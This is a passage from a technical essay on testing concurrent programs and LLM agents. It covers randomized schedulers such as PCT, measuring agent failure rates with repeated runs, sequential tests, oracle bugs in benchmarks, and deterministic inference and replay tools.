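The guarantee weakens quickly for deeper bugs. With depth 3, the same program would need about 12 million runs. *Controlled Concurrency Testing via Periodical Scheduling* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests PCT on a program of about 25 lines, simplified from a real security flaw, with three bugs. PCT often found the first, in which a thread follows a null pointer. It found the second, in which a thread uses memory after another has released it, in about 0.15% of runs. It never found the third, in which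 both threads release the same memory, which takes at least five switches between threads. Wen and colleagues' own tool, which enumerates schedules, found all three, so enumeration may well be the better choice for a deep bug in a small program.

### How PCT performs on real programs

PCT usually triggers shallow bugs much more often than it guarantees. Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs a million times under heavy load and a million times under PCT. The heavy-load runs never triggered a known bug in pbzip2, a compression program, whereas PCT triggered it in 70% of runs, against a guaranteed minimum of about 0.01%. The heavy-load runs also never triggered the known bug in Dryad, whereas PCT triggered it in 16% of runs, against a guaranteed minimum of 0.002%.

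The guarantee assumes that each priority change must happen at one exact step, but often a change at any of several steps will trigger the bug. The faulty code may also run many times in a single test. In the work-stealing queue, adding threads lowered the guaranteed probability of finding the bug but raised the measured probability, because each extra thread created another opportunity for the bug to occur.

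PCT needs some adjustments to work on real software. A high-priority thread may loop while it waits for a low-priority thread, which PCT would never run. The tool therefore sometimes lowers the priority of a thread that seems stuck, which can push the detection rate slightly below the guarantee. On one program, it triggered the bug in 49.2% of runs instead of the guaranteed 50%. The tool also changes priorities only at operations through which threads can affect each other. This reduces $k$ by several orders of magnitude, though for Firefox it was still in the millions. PCT still found a previously unknown bug in Firefox and another in Internet Explorer.

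Burckhardt and colleagues also compared PCT with CHESS, Microsoft's systematic testing tool. CHESS needed about 200 runs to find a bug in the work-stealing queue, while PCT found it on its sixth run. But PCT's measured probability of finding the bug in a given run was 0.002, which implies an average of 500 runs, so finding it on the sixth was probably luck.

### A larger comparison

Thomson and colleagues provide better evidence, using the 49 buggy programs mentioned earlier, a benchmark they call SCTBench. They gave every method up to 100,000 schedules per program. (For two slow programs, the limit was 10,000.)

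| Method | Bugs found, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| PCT with $d = 3$ | 48 |
| PCT with $d = 2$ | 46 |
| Delay bounding | 45 |
| Random choice at every step | 43 |
| Preemption bounding | 38 |
| Depth-first search with no bound | 33 |
| PCT with $d = 1$ | 24 |

PCT's lead over delay bounding is smaller than it looks. The three bugs that only PCT found are in programs with many threads, and delay bounding found the same bugs in versions with fewer threads. Stress tests use many threads to raise the chance of an unusual execution order. A controlled scheduler can produce that order without the extra threads, so a tester using one would normally create as few as possible.

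Every method missed a shared-stack bug that reportedly needs five preemptions to trigger. Thomson and colleagues tried another 100,000 runs of PCT with $d = 6$, which also missed it. This is unsurprising, because PCT's guaranteed chance of finding a bug is tiny at that depth. A random scheduler in a different tool found the bug after 75,058 schedules.

Random choice at every step found 43 bugs, which is odd given how badly it does on the constructed program. Thomson and colleagues had expected it to be ineffective and tried it partly because a reviewer suggested it.

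Random scheduling succeeded partly because many of the bugs were easy to trigger. In 18 of the 49 programs, more than half of the random schedules triggered the bug, and in 8 of those, all of them did. For five of these eight programs, the depth-first search tried every possible schedule and each one triggered the bug, so these five bugs are not concurrency bugs by Burckhardt and colleagues' definition.

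Easy bugs can't fully explain random choice's success, though. It also found the bugs in four versions of the work-stealing queue, three of which preemption bounding missed. Thomson and colleagues suggest that these bugs can occur at many points in a run, and that extra preemptions seldom prevent them.

The pointer example shows when coin flips work and when they don't. Suppose the threads do some unrelated work before they reach the faulty code, and the scheduler can interrupt that work at any step. The chance of a crash in one run is then:

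| Unrelated steps beforehand | Coin flip at every step | PCT with $d = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 in each thread | about 1 in 110 | 1 in 4,006 |
| 1,000 in thread A only | 1 in $2^{1002}$ | 1 in 2,006 |

Coin flips move both threads forward at about the same rate. If the threads have similar amounts of work, they tend to reach the faulty code at around the same time, and coin flips easily beat PCT. But if one thread has to wait while the other takes a thousand steps, coin flips will essentially never find the bug.

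SCTBench contains a real program of this kind, a search tool whose bug appears only if a thread stops early and stays stopped until other threads have finished. Random choice missed the bug, but PCT and delay bounding found it.

The papers that introduced preemption bounding and delay bounding did not compare how many bugs those methods found with how many a random scheduler finds. Thomson and colleagues conclude that every new method should be compared with a random scheduler, and that finding the easy bugs in SCTBench should be a minimum requirement. The same comparison would be useful for any benchmark of rare failures, because a failure that a simple method triggers half the time can't be used to show that a sophisticated method is better.

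### Random scheduling on everyday tests

Most SCTBench programs are small. Li and colleagues built their tool, Fray, to apply random scheduling to large Java programs without changing the source code. Fray adds locks around the places where threads synchronize and uses them to let one thread proceed at a time.

Li and colleagues ran Fray on 2,664 existing tests from the data-streaming system Kafka, the search library Lucene and Google's Guava library. The projects run these tests routinely and expect them to pass. Fray made 371 of them fail, and the researchers traced the failures to 18 bugs. Developers have confirmed 16 of the bugs and fixed 12. Some of the tests had failed occasionally before, but the developers could not reproduce the failures.

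Fray can use different random schedulers. One of them, partial-order sampling, gives threads random priorities as PCT does. But when a thread is about to use a shared resource, it also draws new priorities for the other threads competing for that resource. On a slightly smaller set of 2,655 tests, with ten minutes for each, the results were:

| Scheduler | Failing tests | Failing tests not involving timers | Separate bugs reported |
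|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-order sampling | 363 | 159 | 17 |
| PCT with $d = 3$ | 323 | 125 | 9 |
| Random choice at every step | 291 | 141 | 11 |

Failures that involve timers are somewhat suspect, because Fray may, for example, let a ten-second pause end before another thread has taken a single step. Java allows this, but it would hardly ever happen in practice, and some developers considered such failures false alarms. When these failures are excluded, random choice at every step made more tests fail than PCT did and found more distinct bugs. Random choice therefore did well outside SCTBench too.

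### Using knowledge of the program

Several newer schedulers do better by concentrating the randomness on steps that seem likely to matter. Zhao, Wolff and colleagues (2025) select a subset of a program's steps and try to make every order of those steps equally likely. Coin flips don't do this when one thread has much more work than another. In the case where only thread A has 1,000 unrelated steps, just one of the 1,003 possible schedules crashes. If all schedules were equally likely, the chance of a crash would be 1 in 1,003, instead of 1 in $2^{1002}$ with coin flips.

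*XRust* (2026) adds a similar idea to PCT for testing Linux drivers. Its analysis looks for pairs of memory accesses that might interfere, and PCT then concentrates its priority changes there. If this cut the number of places for a change from 1,000 to 50 in the earlier example, the guarantee would improve from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 200, and 600 runs would give about the same assurance as 12,000 did before. But the improved guarantee would cover only bugs that a change at one of those 50 places can trigger, and more runs wouldn't help find a bug that needs a change at a place the analysis missed.

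The most recent comparison is in *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026). It used a benchmark of 15 programs of 3,000 to 26,000 lines, in five versions each, with 1,500 inserted bugs. Given five hours per version, Zhao and colleagues' scheduler found 731 of the bugs. PCT found 489 with $d = 10$ and 413 with $d = 3$, and random choice at every step found 439. PCT and random choice found nearly all of theirs within about an hour.

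All the tools used a single input per version, and some of the bugs need a different input, so no tool could have found all 1,500. PCT's guarantee doesn't cover those bugs, and neither does a systematic search's.

Zhang and colleagues' own tool found 769. It uses a language-model agent to read the code and guess which few orderings might cause a failure. The agent here is the tester, not the system under test. The scheduler enforces those orderings and chooses the rest at random. The tool's lead over Zhao and colleagues' scheduler is small and uneven. In one program it found only 36 bugs, while the other scheduler found 60. On a separate set of 52 small programs, it usually needed far fewer schedules than the other tools but took hundreds of times longer, because the agent needs time to reason. Nobody can put a minimum probability on the agent guessing correctly, so the tester gives up the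 guarantee.

### Choosing what to randomize in an agent

These results all come from ordinary programs, so they apply to agents only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a tester should decide which of an agent's choices to randomise, and with what probabilities, instead of accepting whatever variation the model and its surroundings produce.

The timing and failure of tool calls seem the best things to randomise first, because nobody knows their true probabilities anyway. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls per run, and its harness pays a refund twice if one particular call times out. On a quiet test server, that call might never time out. If the tester makes one randomly chosen call time out in each run, each run has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering the bug, and the chance of missing it in 59 runs is below 5%. If the bug also depends on what the model does after the timeout, the chance per run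 is lower, and the tester may not know by how much.

The model's choices already have probabilities, but a tester can change them to find rare failures sooner. The refund agent makes both of its slips, and so pays the wrong customer, once in 2,500 runs. A tester needs about 7,500 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing this failure. If the tester raises the probability of every unusual action from 0.02 to 0.1, the failure occurs once in 100 runs, and 300 runs are enough for the same chance of seeing it.

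The failure rate in such a test is far higher than the true rate, just as PCT's 70% on pbzip2 doesn't measure how often the program crashes for its users. But the tester knows that each slip was five times as likely as usual, so the true rate is $5 \times 5 = 25$ times lower, or 1 in 2,500. The tester can't make this correction for threads, because the operating system's probabilities are unknown. To make it for a real agent, the tester would need the model's original probability for every choice the test altered, given everything that had happened in the run before that choice.

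A random scheduler has a practical advantage over systematic search that may matter for agents. Thomson and colleagues note that it can still run when a program has other sources of variation, such as network replies, although the tester can then no longer count on replaying a failure. PCT's guarantee would not hold in that case, because its proof assumes that the schedule alone determines whether a run fails.

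## The case for repeating runs and measuring failure rates

Testers who don't change an agent's probabilities don't need to correct the failure rate they measure. If they run the agent many times under the conditions customers will use it in, the share of runs that fail estimates the share that will fail for customers.

Repeating runs to measure a failure rate works badly for threads, because their timing differs from machine to machine. It works better for agents, because their random sampling is part of the product. A company that deploys a refund agent at temperature 1 can use the same sampling in its tests.

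Repeating runs also requires no control over the model. It works through a provider's ordinary API and captures variation from sources the tester can't see, such as batch sizes on the provider's servers.

Repeated runs also measure how often each failure happens. In the refund example, the agent pays the wrong customer in one of every nine possible trajectories, but in only one of every 2,500 runs. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent needs the second rate, which it can multiply by the number of refunds and the average loss per failure to estimate its expected losses. It couldn't make that estimate from a search that only showed the failure was possible.

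A failure rate measured in testing is a good estimate of the rate in deployment only if the conditions are similar, because failure rates can be very sensitive to conditions. *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests* (Lam, Winter et al., 2020) describes a Java test that failed in 39% of runs on its own but in 11% of runs as part of its full test suite. The test has a time limit, which it exceeds less often in the full suite because earlier tests trigger a compiler that makes the code faster.

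### What programmers do with unreliable tests

Programmers have rerun unreliable tests for years, though usually to decide whether they can ignore a failure. Luo and colleagues looked at why such tests are unreliable. They inspected 201 fixes to flaky tests in 51 open-source projects and could identify the cause in 161. Three causes accounted for most of these:

| Cause | Fixes, out of 161 | Example |
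|---|---|---|
| The test doesn't wait properly for a result | 74 (46%) | A test starts a server, pauses for two seconds and assumes the server is ready |
| Threads interfere with each other | 32 (20%) | One thread changes a collection while another is reading through it |
| The result depends on the order of the tests | 19 (12%) | A test reads a file that another test was supposed to write first |

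Random numbers, the closest counterpart to token sampling, caused only 4 of the 161 cases of flakiness. Most flaky tests therefore have a timing or ordering fault that a programmer can remove, and the fixes for thread interference removed the flakiness completely in all 32 cases. But 20 of the 74 fixes for improper waiting just added or lengthened a pause, so the test failed less often but could still fail. Similarly, developers who improve an agent's instructions or switch to a better model usually make a failure rarer without eliminating it, and they can only find out how much rarer by measuring.

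The usual response to a failed test is to run it again. Google's rule is to rerun the test ten times and label it "flaky" if any rerun passes, a standard that a buggy program can easily meet. If a bug makes a test fail 90% of the time, the chance that all ten reruns fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the rule would label the test flaky 65% of the time. If the bug makes the test fail half the time, the rule would almost never treat the failure as genuine.

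Google had good reason to want a quick way to filter out flaky failures. Its blog post (Google, 2016) reported that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree, and that about 84% of changes in test results from passing to failing involved a flaky test. When a reader asked how many of those failures came from real bugs, Google replied that it kept no accurate count.

Ten may not be a sensible number of times to rerun a failed test. Lam and colleagues ran Java test suites 4,000 times each and found 107 flaky tests, half of which failed in fewer than 0.5% of runs. About 88% of the 107 never failed more than five times in a row, so five reruns after a failure would have produced a pass. Ten reruns would have helped with very few of the others, since most of those failed dozens of times in a row.

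### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Google's rule treats one success in many attempts as enough. This is reasonable for some uses of agents, such as writing code when a reliable test can pick out the attempt that works. It is a bad standard for refunds, where each customer gets only one attempt. Researchers use different measures for the two situations. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and its runs are independent, then

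$$\text{pass@}1 = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but the probability that it succeeds all eight times is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

For a benchmark with many tasks, researchers calculate these values for each task and then average them. The order matters because two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they solve each task. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Both have a pass@1 of 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second agent is much easier to work with because users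 can learn which tasks not to give it.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so it has to come from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeded in $c$ of $m$ runs, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

These count the possible groups of $k$ runs from the $m$. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 252 ways to pick five runs, and 126 of them exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power would give 59%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

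### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues provide some of the best data on how much agents vary. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project, with automated tests as the oracle. They tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures (0 and a recommended setting), and ran each of these twelve combinations ten times on every task, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

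Most published scores come from running each task once. Across the twelve combinations, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in the same harness at the same temperature, so someone who ran it twice could have reported a five-point improvement without changing anything.

The typical standard deviation between scores was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that level, a researcher needs nine runs of the benchmark per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs for a one-point improvement. Comparing two agents on 500 tasks would therefore take 9,000 trajectories in the first case and 36,000 in the second. These numbers cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, and using a different set of tasks would add more variation.

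Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. In each of the six pairings of model and harness, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the recommended setting, although ten runs are too few to show that it increased. In one harness, temperature 0 also cut the success rate of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chose temperature 0 to get repeatable results would have measured a much worse agent than the one customers use.

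The runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the median position of the first difference between two runs was the fifth token. At temperature 0 it was the 56th, still within the first 1% of a trajectory. Many of these first differences must be harmless changes of wording, so their position doesn't show when the runs' outcomes are settled.

The ten runs also allow estimates of pass@5 and pass^5. The table compares two agents at their recommended temperatures with imaginary agents that have the same average success rate but find every task equally hard:

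| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same average, all tasks equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Same average, all tasks equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Both real agents are far more consistent than their imaginary counterparts, which means many of their failures come from tasks they nearly always fail. Luck still matters a lot. DeepSWE-preview solves about a third of the tasks in a single attempt, but fewer than half as many in all five of five attempts. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the success rate most for Devstral-2 in the other harness at temperature 0, by 24.9 percentage points.

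A steady average can hide much of this variation. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and an irritable one. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, the agent passed the automated checks every time on 15, failed every time on one and gave mixed results on 16. The paper describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable cases, but that set is half of the combinations tested.

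### How many runs it takes to notice a decline

Developers most often want to know whether a change has made the agent worse. Suppose an agent used to succeed 90% of the time, and after a change to its instructions it succeeds 80% of the time. Ten runs are far too few to detect the drop reliably. An agent that still succeeds 90% of the time gets eight or fewer successes in 26% of ten-run tests, while one that has fallen to 80% gets nine or ten successes in 38% of them.

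The number of runs needed depends on how often the tester is willing to be wrong. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an agent that is still at 90%, and a 10% chance of missing a fall to 80%. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Over $n$ runs, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That is $0.3/\sqrt{n}$ for an agent at 90% and $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ for one at 80%.
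2. The tester raises the alarm if the measured rate is below some cutoff. To keep false alarms to 5%, the cutoff must be 1.645 standard deviations below 90%.
3. To keep misses to 10%, the cutoff must also be 1.28 standard deviations above 80%.
4. These two distances have to fit exactly into the gap of 0.10 between the two rates:

$$\frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 1.28 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.10.$$

This gives $\sqrt{n} \approx 10.1$, so $n$ is about 101, and the cutoff is about 85%. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the same calculation gives about 360 runs, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

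The calculation treats the old rate of 90% as known. If the tester has to measure both versions, each needs about 215 runs. Bhardwaj also says about 100 runs are needed, but the formula he cites gives about 190. At his estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run on an expensive model, testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

With fewer runs, a test should be able to return "inconclusive". Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate and compares it with the required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the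 lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes.

A tester who keeps adding a few runs after an inconclusive result and checking again will pass bad agents more often than the 95% confidence level suggests, because each check is another chance for the interval to clear the pass threshold by luck.

### Stopping early

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every run without increasing the error rates. AgentAssay uses a standard one, the sequential probability ratio test, which tracks how much better a success rate of 80% fits the results so far than a rate of 90%.

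The ratio starts at 1. A success is less likely at 80% than at 90%, so each one multiplies the ratio by $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$. A failure is twice as likely at 80%, so each one doubles it. With the same error rates as before, the tester stops when the ratio either reaches $0.90/0.05 = 18$ and reports a decline, or falls to $0.10/0.95 \approx 0.105$ and passes the agent. Five failures in a row from the start are enough to report a decline, and twenty successes in a row are enough to pass the agent.

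Under these settings the test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the agent is still at 90% or has fallen to 80%. That is roughly half as many as a test with a fixed number of runs needs. If the true rate is 85%, the average rises to nearly 80 runs.

Bhardwaj reports a larger saving. He compared a fixed test of 100 runs with a sequential one, using four models on online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, a saving of 78%. However, the agents succeeded in every run, and a sequential test always stops at the same early point when there are no failures. The 78% is therefore the saving for an agent that never fails. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the calculation above suggests a saving closer to 46%.

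The perfect success rate also means the experiment included no decline for a pass-or-fail test to detect. Bhardwaj writes that such tests had no power, while AgentAssay's "behavioral fingerprints" had a power of 86% (79% or 80% elsewhere in the paper). A fingerprint is a list of numbers describing a trajectory, such as how often the agent used each tool and how many steps it took. The fingerprints evidently detected differences in behavior, but since every run succeeded, nothing suggests that those differences mattered to a user. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation.

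The tasks were also tiny, averaging about 1,600 tokens per run, compared with roughly 426,000 in the coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues. AgentAssay's results may therefore not carry over to agents that work for hours.

AgentAssay claims a saving of 100% from analyzing stored trajectories instead of running the agent. This is useful for checking whether past runs broke a rule, or for measuring how much of an agent's behavior the tests have covered. But as Bhardwaj acknowledges, stored trajectories cannot show whether a new version is worse, because the new version hasn't produced any yet. Reusing the old version's trajectories for that comparison saves at most half the runs.

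### When the test is at fault

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the oracle is right. In three of the flaky tests that Lam and colleagues examined, earlier runs affected later ones. The tests shared a pool of 152 network ports, and each marked a port as taken by creating a file that it never deleted. After about 50 runs on the same machine, the ports ran out and every later run failed. Over 100 runs, the tests appeared to fail at random about half the time, although the failures were not random. An agent test that leaves altered orders in a shared database could go wrong in the same way, so each run should start from a fresh copy of the database. Bhardwaj adds that a provider may store and reuse its responses to identical requests, or update the model partway through a test.

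The oracle may also reject acceptable behavior. In three of the 32 thread-interference fixes that Luo and colleagues studied, the program could correctly do several things but the test accepted only some of them, so the developers changed the test. Tests of agents are especially prone to this mistake, because agents can complete most tasks in many ways.

An oracle that accepts too much is harder to notice, because people rarely investigate successes. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a benchmark where agents handle customer-service requests from a simulated user. The oracle compares the final state of the shop's database with the state that a correct solution would produce. To work out the correct state, it resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it never restores the state the agent left.

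This problem doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the oracle records the agent's database before resetting it. But Chen's harness scored each session again after it ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the oracle compared that solution with itself, and an agent that said goodbye without doing anything would have passed the database check.

Chen had collected 4,320 sessions from four agents before finding the fault, and corrected the scores by repeating each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The agents did not all lose the same amount, so the ranking changed too:

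| Agent | Success rate before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

More runs would not have corrected the error. With 4,320 sessions, a simple 95% confidence interval extends less than one point either side of the wrong figure, which was off by almost 29 points. Even the corrected figures may be too high, because the oracle also checks for required numbers in the agent's replies and accepts a match inside a longer number.

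The fault also affected records outside Chen's harness. An earlier audit cited by Chen found the reference solution's actions appended to 1,523 of 2,334 airline-task records in a public archive of τ-bench trajectories. Anyone studying those records could mistake the appended actions for the agent's own.

A few simple checks would have exposed the problem. An agent that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and scoring a session should leave the database unchanged. Chen built these and five other checks into a test suite for oracles and tried it on deliberately broken ones. It caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the broken oracle behaved differently from the original. But Chen designed all the faults, so this result is weak evidence of how many unknown faults the suite would find.

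When testers can't check an agent's result against a database, they often use another language model as the judge. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of trajectories, where each pair had one trajectory from an agent based on each model. The judges picked different winners in 23% of the comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge picked the agent based on its own model family, and in the other 5% each picked the agent based on the other family.

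A judge's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly fails one good run in a hundred. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, this hardly changes the measured failure rate. But if the agent's only failure is paying the wrong customer once in 2,500 runs, the judge will report about 25 false failures for every real one, and the measured rate will mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. The payment records would be a much better oracle for that failure.

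## Can an agent's run be controlled and replayed?

A tester can measure an agent's failure rate without controlling the agent, but the other two approaches need control. Enumerating runs requires returning the agent to a decision point and making it take an action it hasn't tried there, and randomising runs by design requires setting the probabilities of the agent's choices. CHESS could control threads because a single layer of code handled every scheduling choice. But an agent's choices come from a model that often runs on another company's hardware, and the agent's tools may read data that other people are changing.

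### Why temperature 0 does not repeat a run

Two runs can differ even at temperature 0, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers affects how it rounds them. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

According to Thinking Machines, the order changes because the batch of requests changes from run to run, and the same batch gives the same scores every time. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times and add their results as they finish, which would make this a thread-scheduling problem like those in the earlier sections. But Thinking Machines reports that the calculations a language model uses to produce a token almost never work that way.

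*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the chip has only one sum to do, it splits it between two processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If it has four sums to do, it gives each processor whole sums to add from left to right, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two results can differ in their last digits.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

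The remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the engine adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. It is slower because the engine can no longer use the fastest order for each batch. In a test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used open-source engine. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so the same input and seed give the same tokens even above temperature 0. A tester can therefore repeat a run at the temperature customers use. This matters because temperature 0 can change how well an agent performs and still leave its scores varying between runs.

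The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a server generated 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. Adding one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through the slower code, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second. Two newer methods reduce this slowdown. LLM-42 generates tokens with the fast code, then verifies them and redoes any that fail, so its slowdown depends roughly on how much of the traffic needs determinism, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains. CoRun also keeps the fast code, but pads batches to a fixed size while the model is generating tokens. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant engines. CoRun guarantees determinism only while the hardware, the software and the number of chips sharing the model stay the same.

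Caching is a further problem for agents. At every step the harness sends the model the same text as before with a little added, and engines save time by reusing their earlier calculations. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) attributes some differences between outputs to this reuse, even when the server handles one request at a time. SGLang's deterministic mode supports the cache only in some configurations, and its developers measured the 34% slowdown with the cache off, so the slowdown for a long agent run could be quite different.

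By 2026, anyone who runs an open-weight model on fixed hardware can make its output repeatable, though the model will run more slowly. LMSYS recommends doing so mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

### Replaying, restoring and forcing

An agent's tools can behave differently between runs even when its model is repeatable. A tester can control a run in three ways, and not all of them require a repeatable model.

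If the refund agent has paid the wrong customer and the tester has a full recording, the tester can replay the recorded outputs, giving the harness the stored replies instead of calling the model or the tools. The harness then behaves as it did before, but the tester learns nothing new about the model. The tester can also restore the environment, for example by putting the order database back as it was at step 13, and let the model choose again. The model will skip the comparison in only 2% of the new runs, so the failure will usually disappear. Finally, the tester can force an action by making the agent skip the comparison whether or not the model would have done so.

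Enumeration means trying every alternative, including the unlikely ones, so it requires forcing. Replaying is enough to check whether a change to the ordinary code would have prevented a known failure.

### Testing a fix against a recorded failure

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, combine replayed and live steps in a method they call cut-point replay. In one of their six recorded failures, an agent received a request to trade about $1,000 of stock and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the order tool and wants to know whether it would have stopped the sale. The test works as follows:

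1. During the original run, Chronicle saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and decision about which step comes next. The developer has marked these points in the code with one-line annotations.
2. The developer chooses which points to run live in the test. Here these are the order tool and the second model call.
3. The harness starts again. At the first model call, Chronicle returns the stored reply, which orders the sale of 1,000 shares.
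4. The new order tool runs on that order.
5. The second model call runs live, because the tool's answer may no longer be the one in the recording.
6. An assertion checks that the tool refused the order.

The old tool fails this test and the new one passes. If Chronicle also replayed the tool's output, it would return the recorded sale no matter how good the new limit was. When Chawla and Koul replayed everything for all six failures, the repaired code failed the test every time.

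Full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. This is weak evidence about real agents, because Chawla and Koul used a deterministic stand-in for the model. With a real model, the stored replies would be just as stable, but step 5 would not be.

They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see whether the tests would catch them. The tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 could not be caught with these recordings because they did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input. The other 31 altered details that the assertion is designed not to check, such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but a limit far too high for other customers could still pass the tests as long as it blocked this one order.

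Chronicle matches calls by name and number, so the third call to a tool gets the third stored result. If the new code makes an extra call, the test stops with an error. If it makes the same calls in a different order, Chronicle may not detect the change. It also can't control a source of variation that the developer forgot to mark, much as CHESS couldn't replay a choice that its layer missed.

### What counts as the same run

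Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, use a stricter check. Their tool, SymTrace, compares the content of every request with the recorded one and stops at the first mismatch. They give four conditions for replaying a run exactly up to a chosen point:

- The task, the starting state, the code and the settings are the same as before.
- Given the same inputs and the same replies from the model and tools, the rest of the system always does the same thing.
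- The recording contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the system's state.
- The replay tool returns a stored result only after checking that it belongs to the current request.

The model does not have to be deterministic. However, returning a stored tool result does not repeat what the tool did. If step 5 created an order in a database, replaying the reply "order created" does not put the order back, and a later live step may fail to find it. The tester also has to restore the database.

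Liu and Lu (2026) show in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* that restoring an environment can be hard even when all of it is simulated. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated phone, music, email and payment apps. They re-executed the agents' recorded code from 71 failed runs, without calling a model, using two methods. One used the original random seed, and the other also reset the seed before every step. A run counted as reproduced only if two separate attempts matched the recording.

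| What had to match | Reproduced with the original seed, out of 71 | Reproduced with the seed reset at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

(The last run took too long to finish.)

Of the 29 runs that failed the strictest check with the original seed, 25 first differed in text about when a login token expired. This difference probably wouldn't matter to most agents, though Liu and Lu point out that a live agent could react to changed text. The other four printed the right text and got the right verdict but left different data in the database.

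Two reconstructions can pass all three checks and still not be equivalent. Liu and Lu took one run that both methods had reproduced and added the same request for a password-reset code to each copy. The replies were identical, but the databases no longer matched, because the random number generators had reached different points in their sequences and produced different codes. When they set both generators to the same point, the difference disappeared.

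Either code would have worked for the user, so that difference was harmless. A second experiment on the same run had a more serious result. One copy had issued 20 different login tokens during the run, and the other had issued the same token every time. Liu and Lu added a program that logged out, which canceled the current token, and then tried to change a playlist with the first token. The change succeeded in the copy with 20 tokens but failed in the other, because logging out had canceled its only token.

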